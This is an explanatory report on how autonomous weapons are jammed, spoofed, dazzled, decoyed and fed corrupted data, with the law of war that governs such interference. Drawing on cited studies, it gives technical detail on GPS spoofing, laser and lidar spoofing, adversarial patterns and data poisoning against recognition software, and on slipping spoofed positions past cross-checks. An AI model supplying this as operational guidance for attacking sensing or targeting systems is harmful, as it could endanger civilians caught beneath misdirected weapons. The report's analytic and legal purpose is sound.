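# Interference with autonomous weapons: jammed sensors, corrupted data and the law of war

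## How autonomous weapons find targets, and the rules of war that apply

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It finds them with sensors and software, and in many recent designs the software has learned from examples what a target looks like. An opponent can therefore defeat the weapon without shooting it down. Noise can drown out the signals it needs, a decoy or painted pattern can fool its camera, and corrupted training data can leave it with a fault before it reaches the battlefield. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It permits most deception of an enemy but forbids some, under rules that states drafted with human enemies in mind.

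In this report, the fielding side is the party that uses the weapon, and the interfering side is the party that jams, deceives or corrupts it. Lawyers have written mostly about the fielding side. The legal scholar Kwik (2024) noted in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that the interfering side had received little attention, although its actions may decide where the weapon strikes.

This report's definition of an autonomous weapon follows that of the US Department of Defense. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many scholars share it. It is broad enough to cover weapons that an operator can override, provided they can also act without the operator. It also covers equipment that armies have owned for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar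 transmitters, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines. In 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds the condition that the weapon can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood doubt that this condition excludes many weapons, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

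A broad definition of autonomous weapons does little harm to the study of interference. A landmine fires in response to a pressure reading and a modern drone in response to the output of a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples), and an opponent who can fake the right input can fool either. With a neural network, an opponent can also corrupt the data it learns from.

### From activation to strike

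On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of that drone and others like it. The New York Times reported their findings, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises that report. The findings make it possible to follow one autonomous weapon from launch to explosion.

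People make their choices when they activate the weapon. An operator programs the drone to fly toward a place, such as a particular petrol station, and the drone carries images of the terrain along the route and software that recognises certain kinds of object. The Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, so nobody could redirect them or call them back.

Next the drone has to navigate. Many weapons rely on satellite navigation, which an opponent can jam (block with noise) or spoof (replace with a false signal that the receiver accepts as real). The Molniya can instead compare its camera's view with the stored terrain images. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute, traces this method to American Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s. The guidance unit that does this job in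 Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, but a computer the size of a credit card is now enough.

Near its destination, the drone starts looking for a target. Recognition software typically works frame by frame, using a neural network to mark regions of the image that might contain an object and to give each region a score, usually between 0 and 1, for every category the network has learned. A region might score 0.93 for "propane tank" and 0.04 for "lorry". The score reflects how well the region matches patterns in the training examples, and those patterns may differ from the ones a person would use. Kwik gives the example of a model that copes with the heaviest snowstorm but fails because of a bumper sticker.

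The software compares an object's score with a confidence threshold, which the designers or operators set beforehand, and treats the object as a target only if the score is higher. If several objects pass, another rule picks one, perhaps the nearest or the highest-scoring. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until a target appears, follows the same steps but may repeat the search for much longer.

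The drone then locks on and steers itself to the target. The Zaporizhzhia strike went wrong at this stage. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the developers had reportedly trained the system to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building beside the petrol station and exploded nearby. On that account, the recognition software may have worked as its makers intended. Steering errors can kill civilians as well as recognition errors, and investigators have to tell the two apart before blaming interference.

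An opponent can interfere with this chain at several points. Jamming and spoofing affect the signals the weapon receives. Decoys and camouflage change the scene in front of its sensors, as do adversarial inputs, which are objects, patterns or signals designed to make a trained model give a wrong output. Data poisoning alters the examples the model learns from, possibly years before launch. A hacker who breaks into the code may take full control of the weapon.

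Hacking is technically alarming but legally the simplest of these forms of interference. As Kwik explains, a hacker who seizes a weapon and fires it is conducting an attack and has all the legal duties of an attacker. Interference through signal, scene or training data needs examination because it is harder to classify. The interfering side influences what the weapon does while the side that fielded it still controls it, at least nominally.

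### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A recognition system makes a false positive when it identifies something as a target that is not one, and a false negative when it misses a real target. Raising the confidence threshold for identifying a target reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Suppose a fleet of drones searches an area with 100 military and 900 civilian vehicles. The drones examine each vehicle once and strike every one that scores above the threshold.

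| Threshold | Military vehicles struck | Military vehicles missed (false negatives) | Civilian vehicles struck (false positives) | Civilian share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 49% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 27 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 spares 81 civilian vehicles but lets 25 more military ones escape. No threshold removes both kinds of error, which would take a better model or better sensor data.

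The civilian share of strikes, shown in the last column, depends on where the drones are used as much as on the model. If an area has *M* military vehicles and *C* civilian ones, and fractions *t* and *f* of them, respectively, score above the threshold, the civilian share is *fC* / (*fC* + *tM*). At a threshold of 0.9, the table implies *t* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.01. If the same drones, with the same software and threshold, are moved to a town with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, they strike about 7 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones. The civilian share rises from 11% to nearly 60%, so a test result from one area is a poor guide to the danger in another.

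If the score were the true probability *p* that the object is military, and a wrong strike counted as *k* times as bad as a missed target, firing would be worthwhile only when *p* exceeded *k* / (*k* + 1). The threshold would be 0.5 for *k* = 1 and 0.9 for *k* = 9. The formula can't be applied this simply in practice, because neural networks' scores often overstate how likely the model is to be right, and no rule of IHL lets a commander weigh mistaken strikes on civilians against missed targets in this way. But whoever sets the threshold still judges how much a wrong strike matters before the drone has detected anything.

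Interference disturbs this balance, sometimes indirectly. Suppose the interfering side covers its vehicles with a pattern that lowers their scores, so that only 35 of the 100 still pass the 0.9 threshold. This is camouflage, and it doesn't directly endanger civilians. But the side using the drones may lower the threshold to 0.5 to recover the lost targets. If it does, the drones will strike 90 civilian vehicles instead of 9, even though the interfering side did nothing to those vehicles.

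Launching more drones can make up for missed targets, because a later drone may find what an earlier one overlooked, but it also increases the number of mistaken strikes. Twice as many drones with the same error rate will strike roughly twice as many wrong things. Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that even a 25% error rate would cease to matter to an army that can launch enough cheap autonomous weapons, but this is true only of missed targets.

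### How much autonomy is in use in 2026

Drones now cause most of the deaths in Russia's war against Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, including the many that human pilots still fly by video, so it does not measure autonomy.

Jamming threatens the radio link between pilot and drone, and the two armies have responded to it in different ways. One is to control the drone through an optical fibre that it trails behind it, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that these drones had risen from about a fifth to 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses. A human still fully controls them, so more jamming does not inevitably lead to autonomous weapons.

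The other answer is to let software fly the last stretch. The pilot brings the drone close and chooses a target on the screen, and the software then holds the drone on course even if the link fails. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) described this as the usual pattern in June 2026, with people flying the drones by hand and neural networks recognising objects and steering the final approach. Meduza likewise reported that machine vision was used at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. Because such a drone does not select its target, it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

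The same drone could fall on either side of this line, depending on how its crew uses it. The Ukrainian brigade Khartiia has described drones called Bumblebee that pick a particular target from a stored set, lock on to it and fly to it, with or without a pilot and under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). An operator may also come to approve whatever the software proposes, a danger known as automation bias. Molfar Intelligence Institute, drawing on work by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that as the software offers more targets in less time, the operator has less chance to check each one and may end up merely pressing the button. A pattern that fools the software could then get past the operator as well.

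Weapons that choose their own targets exist on this battlefield, but the evidence is uneven. The best documented case is the strike in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found no antennas, detected no radio transmissions from a group of about six drones, and recovered Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module from the strike was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said its code showed which types of target the drone would attack. These findings all come from one party to the war. Reporters from The New York Times saw the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones and photographed the modules, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Even in this case, a person chose the petrol station, and the software chose what to hit once the drone arrived.

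The evidence for an older case is much weaker. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a claim by a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry that a test two years earlier had used drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) identified the source as the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. According to its account, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed this, and Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that can select and engage targets without a human. If the account is accurate, the protection of civilians in that test depended almost entirely on the choice of area, because drones set to destroy anything have little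 need to recognise what they are striking.

Sources disagree about how far the practice has spread since then. Three days before the Zaporizhzhia strike, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) relayed a claim by the Ukrainian commentator known as Flash that Russia had begun to use the autonomous Molniya on a mass scale. The August reports called the same system experimental and said Russia had been testing it in the city since May. Both descriptions could be true of a weapon that an army tests by launching it in waves. On the Ukrainian side, Fedorov said in the interview *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that a drone that chooses targets and has no radio link to a pilot had carried out strikes in occupied Crimea, but that it "has not been mass produced". As of late 2026, homing on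 a human-chosen target appears to be routine, while target selection by machines does occur but appears to be a small part of the fighting. That could change quickly. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### The law that applies

No treaty deals with autonomous weapons as a class. States have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade, but Small Wars Journal noted that the talks had produced no binding rules as of August 2026. The general rules of IHL therefore apply. Most of the written rules on attacks and deception are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

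The most basic of these rules is distinction. A party may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting). If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol presumes that they are, and a similar presumption covers objects such as houses and schools. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions, so it gives programmers no confidence threshold to use.

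Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one. These duties fall on people, who must fulfil them before launch when they use a drone like the Molniya. They have to rely on the conditions they expect the weapon to meet, but interference changes those conditions.

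The strictest duties apply only to attacks. Article 49 of the Protocol defines an attack as violence "against the adversary", and counts a defender's violence as well as an attacker's. Lawyers disagree about whether jamming or deceiving a weapon can ever be an attack. But Article 57(1) requires the parties to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, so a jamming crew has some duty toward the people beneath the drone even if the jamming is not an attack.

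The Protocol distinguishes lawful ruses from perfidy. A ruse, such as a dummy tank, misleads the enemy without breaking any rule of IHL or abusing its protections. Perfidy invites an adversary to trust in a legal protection, with the intent to betray that trust, as when a soldier feigns surrender in order to shoot. The Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy.

More than 170 states, including Russia and Ukraine, are parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. India, Iran, Pakistan and Türkiye are not parties either. These states are still bound by other treaties and by customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow in the belief that the law requires it. In a large 2005 study, the ICRC concluded that distinction, proportionality, precautions and constant care are all customary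 rules, as are the permission for ruses and the ban on perfidy, and that they apply in civil wars too. The US government criticised the study's method and disputes parts of the Protocol, but it accepts the core principles. Parties and non-parties therefore disagree mostly about details, which can matter a good deal in judging whether a particular trick was lawful.

The law of war generally permits interference with an enemy's autonomous weapons. The Hague Regulations of 1907, to which the United States is a party, already permitted ruses of war, and Additional Protocol I lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. An enemy drone is also a military objective, so a party that may lawfully destroy it may generally disable its sensors too. Kwik treats the newer methods against AI as successors to smokescreens, thermal camouflage and jammers, and writes that countermeasures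 "generally constitute lawful ruses of war". He adds that they do not relieve the attacker of any duty toward civilians. The legal questions therefore concern exceptions, such as using a false signal to gain the protection given to an ambulance, or a pattern that saves a tank by sending the drone into a market.

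## Jamming, blinding and false navigation signals

Armies have interfered with each other's radio signals since at least 1904. Jamming still brings down drones, but it works only on weapons that depend on the jammed signal. The Molniya drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia had no radio link to jam, but they depended on their cameras. Other autonomous weapons depend on satellite navigation, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses).

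### The radio link to the operator

A remotely piloted drone relies on two radio receivers, one on the drone for the pilot's commands and one on the ground for the drone's video. Blocking either is enough to disrupt remote control, as Maksym Teftul of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries explained in Широкун's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026). A receiver can pick out its signal only if the signal exceeds the background noise by some margin, and a jammer raises the noise until that margin is gone. Jammers put out 50 watts or more, well above the power of the transmitters in the drone and the pilot's controller.

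The simplest way to jam a signal is with loud noise. An officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit helps keep Russian drones away from Kyiv, described a subtler method in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026). If the pilot's signal is an Eminem song, he said, the jammer can play another rapper at the same speed. An interfering signal that resembles the real one is harder to separate from it.

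What a drone does after losing its link depends on its programming. It may return to base, land, hover, fly on or fall. Some drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit exploited this by switching its jamming on and off, which could keep such a drone circling until it ran out of fuel. The unit has also sent drones false commands that appeared to come from their operators. For a time, one such command made drones disconnect from their controllers and try to reconnect, but the reconnection failed and they fell to the ground.

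Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200–300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger systems cover much wider areas, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jamming also frequently disrupts Ukraine's own drones.

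If an operator can override an autonomous weapon, jamming the link between them may leave the weapon working and only prevent the operator from calling it off, because the weapon can select and engage targets without the link. Unless the designers programmed the weapon to abort when the link fails, the side doing the jamming may turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one.

### Why satellite navigation is easy to jam

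A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are extremely faint when they arrive. *Signal Design Impacts on GNSS and LEO-PNT L1 Band Acquisition Complexity* (Leclère, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists a minimum received power of −158.5 dBW for the main civilian GPS signal. This is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, since dBW means decibels relative to one watt and every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. Thermal noise at room temperature is stronger, at about −204 dBW per hertz, or −140.9 dBW across the 2.046 million hertz that the signal occupies.

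| At the receiver | Power (dBW) | Relative to the GPS signal |
|---|---|---|
| GPS signal | −158.5 | 1 |
| Thermal noise across the signal's band | −140.9 | 58 |
| One-watt jammer, 10 km away | −116.4 | 16,000 |

The last row assumes a clear line of sight and antennas that favour no direction. One watt is less than many household light bulbs use.

The receiver can normally pick the signal out of the thermal noise because it stores a copy of each satellite's code, a sequence of 1,023 pulses that repeats every millisecond. It multiplies the incoming mixture by this copy and adds up the result. The satellite's pulses reinforce each other while the noise mostly cancels, and after one millisecond the signal is about 35 times as strong as the noise. With the jammer in the table, the noise grows by a factor of about 280, so the same calculation leaves the signal only an eighth as strong as the noise.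 Adding up the result over a longer period recovers some of the loss. But the satellite sends data by flipping the sign of its signal, up to once every 20 milliseconds, and an unexpected flip can cancel what the receiver has accumulated.

The damage also depends on how closely the jammer's frequencies match the signal's. Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, estimate it with a standard formula, given here without its correction for the receiver's filters:

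(C/N₀)ₑ = 1 / [1/(C/N₀) + (J/S) × κ]

C/N₀ is the satellite signal's power divided by the noise power per hertz, and the left side of the equation is its effective value under jamming. J/S is the jammer's power divided by the signal's, and κ measures how much the jammer's frequencies overlap with the signal's. Because κ varies, two jammers of equal power can do very different amounts of harm.

At Jammertest 2024, an open test around the Norwegian village of Bleik, the most powerful jamming exceeded the satellite signal by 24 decibels, or a factor of 250, at distances of up to 73 kilometres, according to *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025). That would not stop every receiver from working. If the jammer spread its power evenly over the band, then by the formula the signal would still be more than six times the noise after a millisecond, which is weak but usable.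 *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that, at the same event, a jammer of only 1 to 1.6 watts substantially reduced the accuracy of a car-mounted receiver.

A weapon that loses satellite navigation may abort, or it may continue with its other sensors. If those are poor, it drifts off course. Jamming can also protect an area without bringing anything down. Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps on which Russian drones began to fly around his unit's position after the unit installed a new system. These detours use up fuel and shorten the drones' range.

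### False positions

A jammed receiver usually loses its position and can report the loss, so the weapon can switch to another navigation method. If the receiver is spoofed instead, it keeps reporting a false position with good signal quality.

The receiver's own readings can still help reveal spoofing. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) compared signal quality with the total power arriving at the antenna. Quality fell steadily as power rose during jamming, but stayed too high for the amount of power during spoofing. A receiver that checks only for weak signals would therefore miss the spoofing.

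The best-known public experiment took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, describe how their team at the University of Texas took over an unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long of a type that police forces used. The drone was hovering about 60 feet above the ground, with the spoofer on a hilltop roughly 620 metres away. The spoofer's signals at first closely matched the real ones, then overpowered them and indicated false movement. When they indicated that the drone was climbing, the autopilot corrected by flying it down.

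False GPS signals distorted the Hornet Mini's height estimate even though the drone ignored GPS altitude and measured height only with its altimeter. Its navigation software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, and the false speed corrupted that prediction. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control.

The experiment leaves it largely unclear how well spoofing would work against military drones. The Hornet Mini used civilian GPS, whose signal format is public, while military receivers can use encrypted signals that are far harder to imitate. Precise control was also difficult even at 620 metres, because the spoofer's operator had to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment. Making a drone crash was much easier, but a crash could still harm civilians below, and a spoofed weapon may hit something neither side chose.

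An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had captured a CIA surveillance drone in December 2011 by jamming its link and then feeding it false coordinates, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. Shepard and colleagues call this claim highly questionable. But they mention a conjecture by other experts that if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian GPS when its military signal failed, Iran could have jammed the military signal and spoofed the civilian one.

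Broadcasting false positions over a large area is less reliable than the White Sands demonstration might suggest. At Jammertest 2024, hills, other obstructions and changing surroundings interrupted the false signals, which were mostly weaker than the jamming. Receivers reported some true positions among the false ones. The signals also reach bystanders. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, 2025) notes a recent surge in spoofing against aircraft.

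### Cameras and infrared seekers

A camera needs enough light, a clear view and contrast between the object and its background. A laser pointed at the lens can take all of these away by overloading the sensor, which covers part or all of the picture with a bright patch. This takes little power at close range. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) reports strong glare in a laptop camera from a 5-milliwatt laser, about as powerful as a laser pointer. Keeping a beam on the lens of a fast drone hundreds of metres away is much harder, and the laser has to be within the camera's field of view.

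Many cheap cameras read their image row by row, so a flickering laser leaves stripes on it. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) recorded these laser stripes with a real camera, added them to driving and surveillance videos, and counted the objects that two widely used recognition models no longer detected. Because the stripes were added to the videos afterwards, the experiment tested the recognition software more than an attacker's ability to hit a moving camera with a laser.

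Dazzling mostly causes false negatives, in which the weapon misses objects that are there. It may also disrupt navigation, because a drone that navigates by matching terrain images uses the same camera to detect objects and find its way. Some small drones also hold their position by tracking the ground's apparent motion beneath them. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of autonomous vehicles, describes projected light that gave such drones false fixed points and made them drift, especially at low altitude or indoors.

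Smoke, an older and cheaper countermeasure, hides a target from an ordinary camera. Longer infrared wavelengths pass through many kinds of smoke, so armies use special mixtures against thermal cameras. Infrared seekers home in on heat, so they can lock on to a flare that burns hotter than the target. A weapon that loses its target in smoke may keep to its last course, search again or pick the next object that meets its threshold for a target, depending on its programming.

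Laser glare in a camera ends when the laser stops, but a strong enough laser can permanently destroy part of the sensor. Work such as *Learning to See Through Flare* (2025) aims to restore images that a laser has spoiled. The treaty on blinding lasers protects human eyesight, so using a laser against a camera raises separate legal questions.

### Radar and lidar

A radar transmits radio waves and calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. The echo makes a round trip, so its strength falls with the fourth power of the distance to the target. Noise from a jammer on the target travels only one way, so it falls with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, the echo is sixteen times weaker but the noise is only four times weaker. A jammer therefore works best at long range, and a radar-guided missile may detect the echo again as it nears the target.

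False echoes can deceive a radar without overwhelming it with noise. An echo that arrives 67 nanoseconds late makes an object seem 10 metres farther away. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reports that researchers made car radars detect nonexistent obstacles or ignore real ones in experiments. One team used a cheap copy of the radar chip to shift measured distances by up to 10 metres either way. The false echo has to match the radar's own signal, so keeping the radar's settings secret gives some protection. But *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes a system called MadRadar that worked out a radar's settings in real time.

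Car radars differ from military ones in power, frequency and design, so these results prove little more than a principle. Russia has used a simpler form of radar deception at scale. Its Gerbera and Parodiya drones are foam or wood decoys, each carrying a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make the decoy resemble an armed Shahed. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites reports that decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, against several hundred thousand dollars or more for a Western interceptor missile. Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys. He proposes that decoys can overload automated classifiers, but says nobody has yet demonstrated this in battle.

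Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a cloud of points that shows the shape of its surroundings. Someone who fires timed pulses at the sensor can add false points or mask real ones. As with radar, most published tests of these attacks involve cars and ground robots.

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) tested spoofing attacks on vehicles that navigate by comparing lidar readings with a map. The researchers mounted a commercial lidar on a ground robot and aimed a device at it that could track moving targets up to 50 metres away. The attack shifted the robot's estimated path by several metres. Adding false points to the lidar readings had worked better in simulation, but removing real ones worked better outdoors. The follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), attacked a lidar with an inertial sensor attached and succeeded in nearly 100% of trials against three localisation programs, even though the inertial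 sensor measured the rig's real movement.

An opponent may not need a laser to deceive a lidar. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers put a traffic cone 4 metres in front of a vehicle and hid it from the lidar with a tilted mirror 60 centimetres wide.

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about how dangerous lidar spoofing is. Spoofers can control only a limited number of points, within a narrow angle, and newer sensors include timing checks and coded pulses. Placing a false object within 5 metres of a vehicle, where it would force an emergency stop, is still difficult against modern equipment. However, a false object farther away may make the vehicle brake if it appears to move, because the software can track it over several frames and predict a collision. A false object could similarly make a weapon swerve or lock on.

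### How jamming encouraged autonomy in Ukraine

Russia jammed Ukrainian communications extensively from the start of its full-scale invasion in 2022. Skydio, an American manufacturer, told CSIS that its X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies and performed so poorly under jamming that the company's reputation in Ukraine suffered. Широкун reports that small jammers for vehicles and trenches became common in late 2023. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) listed jamming among the reasons older drones no longer sufficed and demand grew for new radio links, navigation methods and autonomy.

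The usual response to jamming was software that steers the drone on its final approach. Jamming is strongest near the target, and the software lets the pilot lock on from outside the jammed area. VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, also has a "cruise control" mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction when the signal weakens, so that the drone can cross a jammed zone.

CSIS found that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a successful strike takes one or two guided drones on average instead of five to ten manually flown ones. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the results. A "hit" means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Resistance to jamming accounts for only part of the gain, because the software also replaces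 inexperienced pilots and removes the delay in the video. The most skilled pilots already hit with 30–50% of their drones, so they gain less.

Demand for AI-enhanced drones still grew quickly. Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them in 2024, roughly 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported analyst Kateryna Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI-enhanced drones to make up at least half of its purchases in 2025. No figure here shows that Ukraine met that goal.

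Loss figures are weak evidence of jamming's effect because they can include weapons stopped by other defences. When Ukraine sends 100–150 long-range drones against a well-defended target, around ten arrive, according to a Royal United Services Institute assessment reported by Euromaidan Press (2025), but guns and missiles account for some of those losses. The Ukrainian outlet dev.ua reported that almost 70% of GMLRS guided artillery rockets hit their targets in 2022 and about 8% in 2025, and attributed the fall to better Russian air defence. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* relayed an Institute for the Study of War estimate specific to electronic warfare (EW). The estimate covers two months, but the article is undated and probably older than 2025. A drone counted as "lost" may also still have hit something when it came down.

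On 2 December 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a commentator known as Flash who is now a presidential adviser, wrote that two "domes" of jamming protected Kyiv, one against satellite navigation and the other against radio control. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reported that Shaheds with autonomous guidance were still getting through and hitting the city practically "at random". Russian drones killed at least nine people in Kyiv that day. Beskrestnov did not say what share of the drones were autonomous, or whether the autonomous ones recognised targets or only navigated without GPS.

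If he is right, the jamming worked against the drones it was built to stop, leaving only drones that nobody could redirect. Fibre-optic control is impractical for a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres, so there is more pressure to make long-range weapons autonomous than those used at the front.

### Countermeasures and what they leave exposed

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the weapon's movement, and a computer adds up the measurements, along with their errors, from a known starting point. A constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Better instruments drift less but cost more. Zhang and colleagues also describe experiments in which sound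 waves disturbed the inertial sensors.

Visual navigation can correct this drift by comparing the ground with stored images or by tracking landmarks from frame to frame. It needs recognisable ground in view, so fog, darkness, snow or open water can stop it working. Height can also limit it. Skydio's system at first worked only below 30 metres, because it found too few features to follow higher up, but the company later raised the limit to 300 metres. Широкун reports that Ukrainian systems now suppress both the radio altimeters and the optical navigation of Russian cruise missiles.

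Fibre-optic cable protects the link between pilot and drone, but it limits range, adds weight and can snag or break. The pilot also relies on the drone's camera, and smoke or dazzling can still blind it.

Other defences keep satellite navigation usable. Jamming reaches a receiver from only a few directions, and a receiver with several antennas can combine their signals so that noise from those directions cancels out. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (2025) applies this method to both jammers and spoofers. The number of antennas usually limits the method, because a small array can't cancel signals from too many jammers in different places. Cryptographic signatures prove that a signal's content came from a satellite, but they don't protect against noise. They also don't fully protect against someone who records genuine signals and retransmits them with a delay,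 as the organisers of Jammertest did from a mountaintop.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) recommends checking a drone's satellite position against its inertial or visual one. If the satellite and inertial positions are 500 metres apart, one of them is wrong. But the software has to allow for ordinary error, and a spoofer that shifts the position slowly enough can stay within that allowance. A tighter limit catches more spoofing but also rejects more good readings. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) used a second inertial sensor to shape false positions that might pass the check.

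A vehicle can carry several sensors and still be misled by one of them. The Hornet Mini combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors, but it flew toward the ground because its software blended a false GPS speed into its estimate instead of rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues find that, across vehicles, a false reading usually affects what the vehicle does only if the sensor that produced it dominates the combined estimate. The weight that designers give each sensor therefore matters as much as the number of sensors.

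When two sensors disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. A third, independent sensor can show this, but a drone over a jammed city at night may have lost both satellite navigation and most of its camera view. Its designers have to decide in advance what it should do then. If it aborts whenever its sensors disagree, an opponent can defeat it by causing a disagreement, but if it continues, it may attack on the basis of the false reading.

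## Decoys and patterns that fool image recognition

An opponent can mislead a weapon's recognition software by changing the scene, without interfering with the camera itself. Armies have long used dummies and camouflage to deceive human observers. Software makes different mistakes from people, so it may be fooled by a disguise that any sentry would see through, or not be fooled by a dummy that would deceive a pilot.

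### Dummies, tyres and a cardboard box

A decoy is meant to make a recognition system detect a target that isn't there. If a loitering munition strikes a plywood tank, the attacker loses a munition and the real tank survives. Maurin judges decoys by whether the enemy spends more on them than the deceiver did, and by whether they give the deceiver freedom of action. He expects a new type of decoy to work best when the enemy's software first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise the fake. In 2024 General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, doubted that an inflatable F-35 would convince anyone, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. He said a good decoy has to imitate the real aircraft's signature and the pattern of activity around it.

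Disguise, by contrast, produces false negatives. In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber with tyres laid over its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, a Russian air base some 300 miles from Ukraine. Tyres then appeared on Tu-160 bombers and Su-34 jets. DroneXL (2024) reported that by October 2024 the Tu-95s at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing.

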